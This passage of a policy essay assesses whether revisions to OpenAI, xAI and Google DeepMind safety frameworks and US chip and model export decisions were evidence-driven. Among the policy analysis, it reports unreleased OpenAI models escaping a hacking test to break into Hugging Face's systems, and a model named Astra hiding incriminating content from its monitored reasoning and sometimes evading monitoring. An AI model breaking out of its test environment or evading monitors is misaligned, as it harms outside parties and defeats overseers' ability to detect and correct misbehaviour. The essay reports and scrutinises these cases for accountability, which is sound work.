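None of this is evidence that models are less persuasive than OpenAI had feared, so the change fails the new-evidence test. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the argument unconvincing and pointed to the first version's Critical level for persuasion, which described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. Such a model could plausibly cause harm on the scale OpenAI has in mind. OpenAI may have thought that no model would reach that level soon,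 or that persuasion would only ever be one cause among many, but it didn't say so.

A year later, OpenAI made a better argument in its Frontier Governance Framework. Whether a model sways an election depends on who uses it and how widely, and a test before release reveals little about that, so OpenAI prefers to monitor for influence operations after release. The framework also lists harmful manipulation as a risk again. Its purpose is legal compliance, so legal duties probably explain the return better than any discovery about persuasion. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and describes no capability levels for it, though it does for weapons and cyberattacks.

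The 2025 revision also cut the number of danger levels from four to two. OpenAI dropped Low and Medium because they had played no part in its decisions. It kept High, which requires safeguards before release, and Critical, which also requires them during development. Mowshowitz replied that the lower levels had given people a scale for thinking about different models. Outsiders can no longer see when a model moves from Low to Medium, which makes the timing test harder to apply.

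OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a new list of capabilities that it studies but does not track. The company said that much of the necessary information is secret and that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. That is a reason to doubt OpenAI's ability to measure the danger, but it is little evidence of how large the danger is.

Other parts of the revision were stricter. OpenAI gave AI self-improvement its own thresholds and began requiring safeguards against misaligned models for some internal uses. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the attention to misalignment during internal use, but complained that the framework wasn't much of a commitment because its sections on safeguards generally gave no level of assurance.

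Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. Fortune (2025) reported that he accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" but was glad overall that it had updated the framework. Under the new text, testers should match their methods to the access attackers will have, for example by fine-tuning a model if OpenAI is going to release its weights. This is a sensible way to choose tests, but it also saves OpenAI work on models whose weights stay private.

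The timing of OpenAI's revision is weak evidence of its motive. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists six releases for which the company had published safety findings, starting with GPT-4o about a year earlier. With six launches a year, a revision could easily fall close to one by chance, so that timing could at most double the odds that pressure drove the revision.

### The breach and the Astra finding

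In July 2026, news outlets reported that unreleased OpenAI models had escaped a test of their hacking ability and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was not monitoring the model responsible. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

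In February, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model to reach the High risk level for cyberattacks, and safety experts said that OpenAI had failed to add the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. OpenAI replied that those safeguards apply only when the hacking ability comes "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work for extended periods without human direction, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy (Fortune, 2026). The models in the later Hugging Face breach reportedly worked alone for days, so OpenAI would find it much harder to give that reply about them.

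The February dispute is about how to read a table in OpenAI's framework. For a model at High, the column of required safeguards includes protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use, and sets no condition about autonomy. That condition, introduced by the words "in conjunction with", appears in the next column, which describes the possible harm. OpenAI read the two columns together, so that the safeguard applied only if the model was also autonomous enough, while its critics read them separately. Either reading is possible, but OpenAI chose the one that required less of it. The 2025 revision had put autonomy on the research list, which has no firm thresholds, so OpenAI could decide case by case whether a model was autonomous enough without changing the framework's text.

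News reports in August disagreed on whether Astra, a different unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks or only come close. On 18 August, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had determined Astra presented a Critical risk, while OpenAI still wrote that Astra "may" have reached that level. OpenAI settled the question in later posts.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's finding on Astra | What happened to the work |
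|---|---|---|
| After the breach | None yet | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and stops research runs that could execute code or reach the internet |
| 7 August | Cannot rule out Critical | OpenAI pauses Astra work that does not meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | May be Critical | The largest planned training run is still on hold |
| 28 August | No new announcement | The large run restarts |
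| 1 September | Meets Critical | Some smaller experimental runs are still on hold |
| 3 September | Meets Critical | OpenAI releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI had good evidence for the finding. Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into Astra's training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led tests, it broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

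In the invented Heron example, the developer also found leaked questions but only removed them. OpenAI replaced its suspect test and tested again, even though another high score would bring delays and stricter safeguards. This counts in OpenAI's favour on the symmetry test.

### Did OpenAI follow the rule it had?

OpenAI promised to halt work on any Critical model until it had specified safeguards. It also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before a model reached the Critical level, but it had not done so when Astra reached that level.

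OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that failed its new security controls and continued the rest. The company can argue that this followed the rule, which requires a halt only until safeguards are specified in writing, because it described stricter controls on the same day it first said Astra might be Critical. But the framework sets no standard for safeguards at the Critical level, so in practice OpenAI alone decided when the halt could end. It restarted its largest run four days before announcing that Astra had reached Critical.

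The published results on Astra's safeguards are hard to judge for the same reason. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. The improvement is large, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't say what percentage a Critical model must refuse. The framework tells OpenAI to set a target for each safeguard, so the company probably has such a figure internally.

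OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) does include some unwelcome results. Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol can, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI monitors that reasoning to catch misbehaviour, so this safeguard has become less reliable just as the company needs it more. OpenAI also reports that, in its other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security rules.

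All the measures OpenAI announced in August were stricter than what they replaced. Before the breach, it had monitored internal use of its most advanced models and the training runs it considered riskiest, but not every run in which a model could use tools. It now monitors all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, it monitors every use of tools. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. In the most serious cases, staff must then pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company also isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and now requires more evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended.

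OpenAI's explanations for these steps don't quite match. It told reporters that the measures were part of a broader tightening as models improve, not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But in its own post that day, OpenAI listed the breach first of two developments behind the changes, and in its September post it said it had paused training after the breach to secure its systems. Both accounts could be partly true if OpenAI had already planned some of the measures. A company also has a reason to present stricter rules as planned, because calling them a reaction admits that the old ones were inadequate.

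OpenAI's new framework does not appear to have come out by the end of November 2026. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, said that the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI wants to require structured safety documentation before any large reinforcement learning run continues, and ideally a full, evidence-backed argument about the risk. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, describes safeguards from research to public release. OpenAI has thus changed its practices before its written rules. The rule to watch in the next version is the halt at Critical, because Anthropic removed a comparable promise in February 2026 and OpenAI now knows what it would have to give up to keep its own.

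Outsiders also don't know for certain who carries out the framework. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### Google DeepMind and xAI

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies for SaferAI. They rated each company from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers did the first scoring, and two more reviewed all 780 scores for consistency. The scores were low throughout.

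| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 33 | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 22 | 21 | 27 | 12 |
| xAI | 16 | 22 | 21 | 5 | 16 |
| Median of the twelve | 18 | 16 | 17 | 21 | 20 |
| Best provision for each criterion, from any company | 54 | 47 | 39 | 54 | 75 |

Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 per cent, for a version of its policy that it has since replaced. Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding standard, and they accept that low scores may be natural for such a young field. The last row is therefore a fairer guide to what companies could do now. A company that copied the best existing provision on every point would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

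The scores measure what companies promise in their frameworks, and companies may do more or less than they promise. A company also gets credit for having a threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch anything. Rankings depend heavily on what is measured. Meta scores slightly above Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.

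Of the companies Stelling and colleagues studied, only Google DeepMind had a framework that covered all four risk areas they looked for, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that it listed criteria for including a risk without explaining why the excluded risks fail them. The two companies had access to much the same published research, so the difference probably reflects their views on what a safety framework should cover more than anything either had learned about persuasion.

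Google DeepMind lost points for vague wording, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Stelling and colleagues give less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will", and such small changes can matter as much as a new threshold. Suppose Heron's developer had promised to pause if experts broke the model's filters, then changed "will pause" to "may pause". The test and the limit of 60 would stay the same, but the developer could continue after a failure without breaking its promise.

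The study found that some companies had made their commitments less specific or less firm between versions without clear justification. Some of these changes may have been improvements. For example, a company might replace a precise number with a general description because the number was wrong. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders cannot easily distinguish a legitimate correction from a retreat without a change log that gives reasons.

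xAI provides the most troubling example. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose results on tests of cyberattack capability exceeded the thresholds in the draft. In August it published the final framework without them. Grok 4 also came out without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although xAI's framework commits it to sharing such results.

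In xAI's defence, the thresholds were not yet in force, and companies publish drafts so that they can correct them. The thresholds may also have been too low, if a harmless model could exceed them. The obvious remedy would then be a higher threshold or a harder test, but Stelling and colleagues report neither a replacement nor a reason for the removal. xAI had the second-highest score of the twelve for modelling risks, which means describing how AI might cause a catastrophe, but the lowest for treating them.

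Another review, published in July 2026, found that leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). This agrees with SaferAI's finding but isn't enough for the direction test, which also requires counting the commitments that companies strengthened. OpenAI's 2025 revision alone contained several changes in each direction.

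### How standards can fall in a chain

The clause that lets OpenAI lower its requirements in response to less careful rivals also dates from the 2025 revision. To use it, the company must rigorously confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI also says in the framework that it will share information to support the claim that its safeguards are more protective.

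There is a reasonable case for such clauses. If attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, strict filters on OpenAI's model would obstruct honest biologists and security researchers while preventing few attacks. The clauses also answer the Frontier Model Forum's objection that no developer can easily hold to a fixed standard alone.

Such clauses become a problem when several companies have them. Suppose companies A, B and C offer equally capable models, with filters that block 95, 90 and 80 per cent of attempts at misuse. A newcomer releases a similar model that blocks only 50 per cent. C cites the newcomer and relaxes its filters to 55 per cent, B cites C and goes to 60, and A cites B and goes to 65. Assume that an attacker tries each model once, and that each attempt succeeds or fails independently.

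| Event | Attacker's chance of getting help from at least one model | Percentage points added |
|---|---|---|
| Before the newcomer | 31.6% | – |
| The newcomer releases its model | 65.8% | 34.2 |
| C relaxes its filters from 80 to 55 | 76.5% | 10.7 |
| B relaxes its filters from 90 to 60 | 84.3% | 7.8 |
| A relaxes its filters from 95 to 65 | 89.3% | 5.0 |

Each company remains more protective than the rival it cites, and can truthfully say so publicly. Together they have added 23.5 points to the attacker's chances, on top of what the newcomer added. The later steps also look less harmful than they are. A adds only 5 points by relaxing its filters last, but the same change would have added 21.6 points at the beginning. The condition about overall risk is the one that should stop companies from lowering their standards, but it becomes easier to meet as everyone else's standards fall.

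A and B could have cited the newcomer directly, so the chain matters most if the newcomer later withdraws its model or improves its filters, because A and B can still cite C. OpenAI's clause doesn't require the company to restore its old safeguards when the reason for relaxing them disappears.

The argument for relaxing the filters of the other three is sound if attackers are persistent, because they could keep trying the newcomer's model until it helped, and the other filters would then hardly matter. The argument is weaker if the newcomer's model is less capable or harder to obtain, or if most attackers give up after a few refusals.

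OpenAI uses baselines inconsistently. It judges whether a model is dangerous against a fixed 2021 baseline, but the baseline it uses to decide which safeguards a dangerous model needs changes with its rivals.

The framework also lets rivals' conduct affect decisions in a less visible way. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and any public evidence of how well those companies protect them. The four conditions do not apply to this judgement, so the group could accept somewhat weaker filters because a rival's were weaker still, treat this as an ordinary assessment and announce nothing. Several other companies also measure risk relative to competitors, and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could weaken standards collectively.

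OpenAI did not rely on its rivals when it explained the release of Astra. It argued that Astra's own safeguards reduced the risk enough.

### With and without a stated cause

OpenAI's changes after the breach are much easier to assess than xAI's removal of its thresholds. OpenAI had learned that a research model it wasn't monitoring could attack an outside company. It says the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach. If so, the main fault was that those safeguards didn't cover research, and extending similar protection to research fits the evidence well. Without a stated reason, xAI's change can't pass the new-evidence test or the fit test. Even the most favourable guess, that Grok 4 showed the thresholds were too low, would support raising them rather than removing them.

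OpenAI also does better on the cost test. Fortune describes the August pause as the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety, and OpenAI reports great cost and delays to its research. The sacrifice was limited, since OpenAI released Astra to the public 27 days after first saying that it might be Critical. xAI did not give up anything it would obviously have preferred to keep.

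xAI's timing is worse than the usual case, in which a threshold moves shortly before a launch, because Grok 4 was already on sale. If the final framework had kept the thresholds, Grok 4 would have exceeded them on the day the framework took effect, and xAI would have had to add safeguards, restrict the model or explain why it had done neither. Pressure is the more likely explanation for removing the thresholds altogether, though xAI may have had a technical reason it did not disclose.

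OpenAI was also under pressure, but in the opposite direction. Its model had just broken into another firm's systems, so it had reason to look careful, and the evidence supported the same measures that would protect its reputation. The public record can't show whether OpenAI would have spent as much on monitoring if the breach had stayed private. It would help to know whether the first pauses began before anyone outside the company knew about the breach, and what OpenAI did after earlier, smaller failures that never reached the news.

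## Why has the United States reversed its export decisions on AI chips and models?

In April 2025 the US government stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China. It let the sales resume three months later, and in December it agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's processing power. In June 2026 it barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, then lifted the ban after 18 days. In November it tightened the chip rules again. Officials cited the danger to justify some of these decisions and jobs, revenue or trade to justify others, and they have published almost none of the assessments behind the decisions.

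### How a chip comes under control

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export controls. It measures chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip can usually handle 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so its TPP is about the same for both.

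Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. Nvidia advertises twice that speed for data in which the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero, but BIS doesn't count the higher figure.

BIS set limits on chip exports in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) to stop China from using American technology to modernise its armed forces. Under these limits, a seller needs a licence to send China a data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. Some weaker chips also need a licence, starting at a TPP of 2,400, or 1,600 if the chip packs more processing into each square millimetre. Nvidia then designed the H20 for the Chinese market with a TPP of 2,368, 1.3 per cent below the 2,400 limit.

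| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations a second | TPP | Against the 2023 limit of 4,800 | Against the 2026 limit of 21,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | Below | Below |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,824 | Above | Below |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,912 | Above | Below |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | Above | Above |

A chip over the 2023 limit can still be exported if its seller gets a licence, and the chance of getting one depends on a separate review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses unless the applicant makes an exceptional case, while case-by-case review starts with no presumption.

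BIS can also send a single company an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for something no published limit covers. The government doesn't publish these letters, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), although they often come before a public rule. Officials can therefore reverse a decision by changing the published limit, the review policy or a private letter. An outsider who watches only the published limit will miss most of the changes described here.

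### The H20 in 2025

On 9 April 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia told its investors that the official reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data to and from its memory.

There was a good technical case for this. The H20 calculates slowly, but its memory bandwidth is 4,000 gigabytes a second, not far below the H200's 4,800. Memory bandwidth matters most when running a finished model, and the "reasoning" models that had spread over the previous few months do much more computation at that stage. TPP doesn't measure memory bandwidth, so the score understated how useful the H20 had become.

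The requirement led Nvidia to write off $4.5 billion in unsold H20 stock and purchase commitments. The company had made about $17 billion in revenue from China in its previous financial year.

In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences after all, a change that *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) calls a quiet reversal. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. He also tied the decision to trade talks in which the United States wanted Chinese rare-earth magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 a bargaining chip in those talks. In August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its rival AMD would pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales.

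The trade talks had changed between April and July, but Lutnick's argument about dependence was equally good in both months. No official announced that the supercomputer risk had gone away. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, had told Congress in June that the Chinese company Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, though he also warned against complacency. A shortage on that scale suggests that imported H20s would have added a good deal to China's computing power.

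The payment also raised legal questions, because the export statute forbids fees for licence applications and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Nvidia told investors in late August that the government had not put the arrangement into a regulation.

### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for a 25 per cent fee (JD Supra, 2026). He cited American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers as his reasons (quoted in ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*). On the same day prosecutors unsealed a smuggling case involving $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, including H200s (Introl, *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift*, 2026).

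BIS carried out the decision five weeks later in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule kept the 4,800 limit, so the H200 still needs a licence, but it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

The MI325X, the stronger of the two chips that Trump had already approved, has a TPP of 20,912 and a bandwidth of 6,000. The new performance limit is 0.4 per cent above that TPP. BIS named both chips as examples and gave no other basis for its figures. The figures seem to be based on those two products rather than on a level of performance at which the danger begins.

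Some of the rule's conditions protect security. An independent American laboratory must confirm each shipment's specifications, the seller must confirm that the chips are not for military use, and the buyer must screen customers who would use the chips remotely. Other conditions protect American customers. Exports must not delay their orders or take up factory capacity that would have served them, and for each type of chip, China may receive at most half as much processing power as American customers have received. At that cap, one in three of the H200s sold in the two countries would go to China.

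BIS said the change was necessary for "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI. In the BIS press release, Kessler added that controls should change as technology does, and that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". The rule cites no finding about Chinese chips, smuggling or military use. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the government collected its 25 per cent by having the chips shipped through the United States and charging a tariff on them. The tariff is, at least in form, a tax on imports, which the Constitution allows.

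Between December 2025 and May 2026, Commerce approved licences for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had applied to sell. But in July Kessler told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By August China was admitting some H200s under its own case-by-case import licences, but most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Nvidia made $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). A 25 per cent charge on those sales would be about $600 million.

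### Was there evidence for selling?

Supporters of the sales argue that Chinese chips are improving anyway, so refusing to sell costs American companies revenue and barely slows China. This claim about marginal risk depends on how many chips China can make as well as how good they are. At a House hearing in January 2026, lawmakers and expert witnesses played down the idea that China was about to overtake the United States in AI, but they all warned that more American chips could greatly help China's AI and military ambitions, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026).

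Three months later the CIA, the National Security Agency and two departments gave two House committees a classified briefing. Afterwards the committees' Republican chairmen said that controls on AI chips had "strengthened America's advantage" (House Intelligence Committee, *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China*, 2026). Their statement is some evidence against the sales, particularly because they belong to the president's party. But one of them, Brian Mast, had already sponsored a bill to restrict the sales, and nobody who missed the briefing can check the statement against it.

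Smuggling supports a different argument, that if Chinese buyers will get the chips anyway, the United States might prefer sales it can monitor, with tested chips and named customers. This works only if buyers switch from smuggled chips to licensed ones, and a licensed H200 is a poor substitute for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which remain banned. H200 licences would therefore do little to stop Chinese developers from using Blackwell chips. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on them, possibly in data centres outside China.

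Outsiders can check a prediction that follows from the argument about dependence. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had argued for years that giving up the Chinese market would hurt the American technology industry. If China's developers bought Nvidia chips, they would keep writing software for them, and Huawei would have fewer customers. But the Chinese government saw this too and refused most of the deliveries. When BIS posted its rule, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had already said that China was rejecting the H200, according to a headline quoted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026). The administration went ahead anyway. Its defenders could say that an offer China declines does no harm, and that China did eventually accept some of the chips.

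### Did the danger fall, or did the price of accepting it rise?

A government can approve a sale it used to refuse without changing its mind about the danger. Suppose officials expect a year of chip sales to cause $3 billion of harm and bring American industry $2 billion, so they refuse. If they then learn that Chinese chips are nearly as good, they might lower the expected harm to $1 billion and approve. But they might also approve on the same evidence if the Treasury received a $2 billion fee, and the licences would look the same in either case.

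The fee is also a weaker reason to think the sale serves the national interest than it appears. If Nvidia pays it out of profits, the money moves from American shareholders to the American government, and the country is no better off. The country gains only the part of the fee that Chinese buyers cover through higher prices. The government receives the money either way, so the fee might explain why it wants the sale even if the country gains little.

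The public evidence suggests that the government allowed H20 sales because of what it got in return. It named a risk in April and never withdrew it, and by August it had gained progress on magnets and a share of the revenue. The reasons for the H200 decision are less clear, because its safeguards, laboratory tests and customer screening, can make a sale less dangerous. But they don't explain why the government chose a chip so much stronger than the H20, and Trump announced the sale before BIS had written any of them into a rule. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China*, a forum post, credits "relentless lobbying" by Nvidia. Nvidia certainly lobbied, but companies lobby for good policies as well as bad ones.

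The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler had pressed Commerce staff to speed up approvals. The approved buyers included Tencent (150,000 chips), Alibaba (75,000), Baidu (43,000) and BYD (4,000), which are all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies and together account for 31 per cent of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said this calls into question whether Commerce did any serious security review, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Commerce replied that its January rule had added significant security requirements. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that the Pentagon added some buyers to its list only after Commerce had cleared their licences.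 The 31 per cent therefore overstates the share approved for companies that were already listed.

### The order against Anthropic's models

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued a general rule for exporting AI chips and models, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different treatment for different groups of countries, and for the weights of some of the most advanced models. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation". American allies and the chip industry had also protested against it.

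Thirteen months later, the government imposed a much broader restriction on Anthropic. On 12 June 2026, shortly after the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Lutnick sent it an "is informed" letter. The letter required a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the extension of export controls to models and access to them unprecedented. Anthropic couldn't comply by blocking only foreign persons, so it switched both models off for everyone.

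The letter relied on a section of the export statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a regulation about military intelligence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*. Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to Reuters reporting cited in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026).

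Anthropic and the government disagreed about what had prompted the order. Anthropic said the government was worried about reported ways to bypass the models' safety controls, and that these weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire, 2026, *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*).

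The government withdrew the order in two steps. In a letter in late June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 after determining that appropriate safeguards were in place. The letter also said that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on protocols for releasing the models, but it gave no details, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the remaining restrictions on both models, ending what Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls an 18-day standoff.

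This is the only loosening that officials explained mainly by saying the danger had fallen. The explanation is plausible, because a company can fix a weakness in a model's filters within days. But nobody published what the safeguards were or how they were tested. If Anthropic was right that other models had the same weakness, a concern about foreign intelligence services should have led to similar orders for its competitors. The government may instead have wanted promises from Anthropic, and it got some. Just Security notes speculation that officials were targeting the company after its dispute with the Pentagon. But the order came from a different department, and its quick withdrawal would be odd if the main aim had been punishment.

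According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order beforehand and were not required to. He may be right about the law, but a review by officials not involved in the argument with Anthropic would have been the easiest way to show that the order was based on technical evidence.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

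A Chinese company that can't import a chip can rent time on one in another country. BIS moved to restrict this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Sellers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 758 H200s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,824), or 333 of the stronger B200s. Citing the risk of diversion, BIS also added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. The rule also formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights.

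The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the rule could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, Technopolis News reports. The administration must therefore have had aims other than chip revenue when it issued the rule.

The rule's timing suggests a political motive. Huang had stepped down the week before, partly because of an affair with the head of a firm under investigation for smuggling Nvidia chips into China, according to Technopolis News. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. But the government already knew about the loophole. The two House chairmen had named remote access as one of China's methods after their briefing in April, and Lee (2026), in *Nvidia Chips to China*, has since assembled a timeline of the warnings officials received and what they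 did or failed to do. A rule this long also takes time to write, and Morrison Foerster's lawyers say that people in the industry had generally expected parts of it. So the scandal may have determined when the government issued a rule that the evidence already supported.

In its press release, BIS (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies seldom say that others wrote their rules. Officials above BIS may have thought the agency was too close to the chip industry, or BIS may have wanted others to take the blame. Either way, both the rule and the people deciding it had changed.

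### Applying the six tests

| Test | H20 sales resume (2025) | H200 sales (2026) | Order on Anthropic (2026) | Remote-access rule (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence | Fails | Fails | Passes, if the weakness was new | Passes in part |
| Fit | Fails | Fails | Fails | Unclear |
| Symmetry | No evidence | Fails in part | Doubtful | No evidence |
| Cost | Fails | Fails | Unclear | Passes on revenue, not on politics |
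| Timing | Suspicious | Weak evidence | Weak evidence | Suspicious |

The order on Anthropic fails the fit test because it went far beyond its stated purpose. Concern about Chinese and Russian intelligence officers doesn't justify cutting off a Canadian engineer in Anthropic's own office. Officials might reply that a spy can pose as a Canadian, and that a quick, broad order was safer than a narrow one while they investigated. That could justify a few days of caution, but it is a weaker reason for leaving other companies' models alone.

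The H200 decision partly fails the symmetry test because China's refusal to buy the chips undermined an official argument for selling them, yet officials still allowed the sales. If Chinese companies had rushed to order H200s, the same officials could have cited the orders as proof that the policy worked. Officials could keep the policy under either result, so the argument did little to determine it.

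On the direction test, US policy shows no steady drift towards looser rules that could reveal a commercial motive. Since January 2025 the government has tightened controls four times (the diffusion rule, the H20 licence, the order on Anthropic and the remote-access rule) and loosened them four times (shelving the diffusion rule, releasing the H20, allowing the H200 and lifting the order on Anthropic). The number of reversals is still a warning, because Augenblick and Rabin's result suggests that officials should be more certain by now if evidence had driven so many, and US policy shows little sign of settling. The comparison is loose, since the eight decisions concern different things and two administrations made them. Those differences don't explain the H20 reversal as easily, because it concerned one chip and one buyer country and happened within three months.

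Trade and revenue together are the most likely explanation for the return of the H20, and they probably mattered more than new evidence for the H200. Officials came close to saying so. Both decisions were mostly strategic or commercial and were made in the open, and a voter may reasonably think that magnets or market share were worth the risk. The remaining complaint is that officials never said how large they thought the risk was.

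### Why outsiders see so little

Companies apply for export licences in confidence, letters to individual companies are private, and the intelligence about China's military is classified. There is a good reason for each kind of secrecy. Applications contain customers' names and prices, and if an estimate of what China lacks were published, China would know what to buy.

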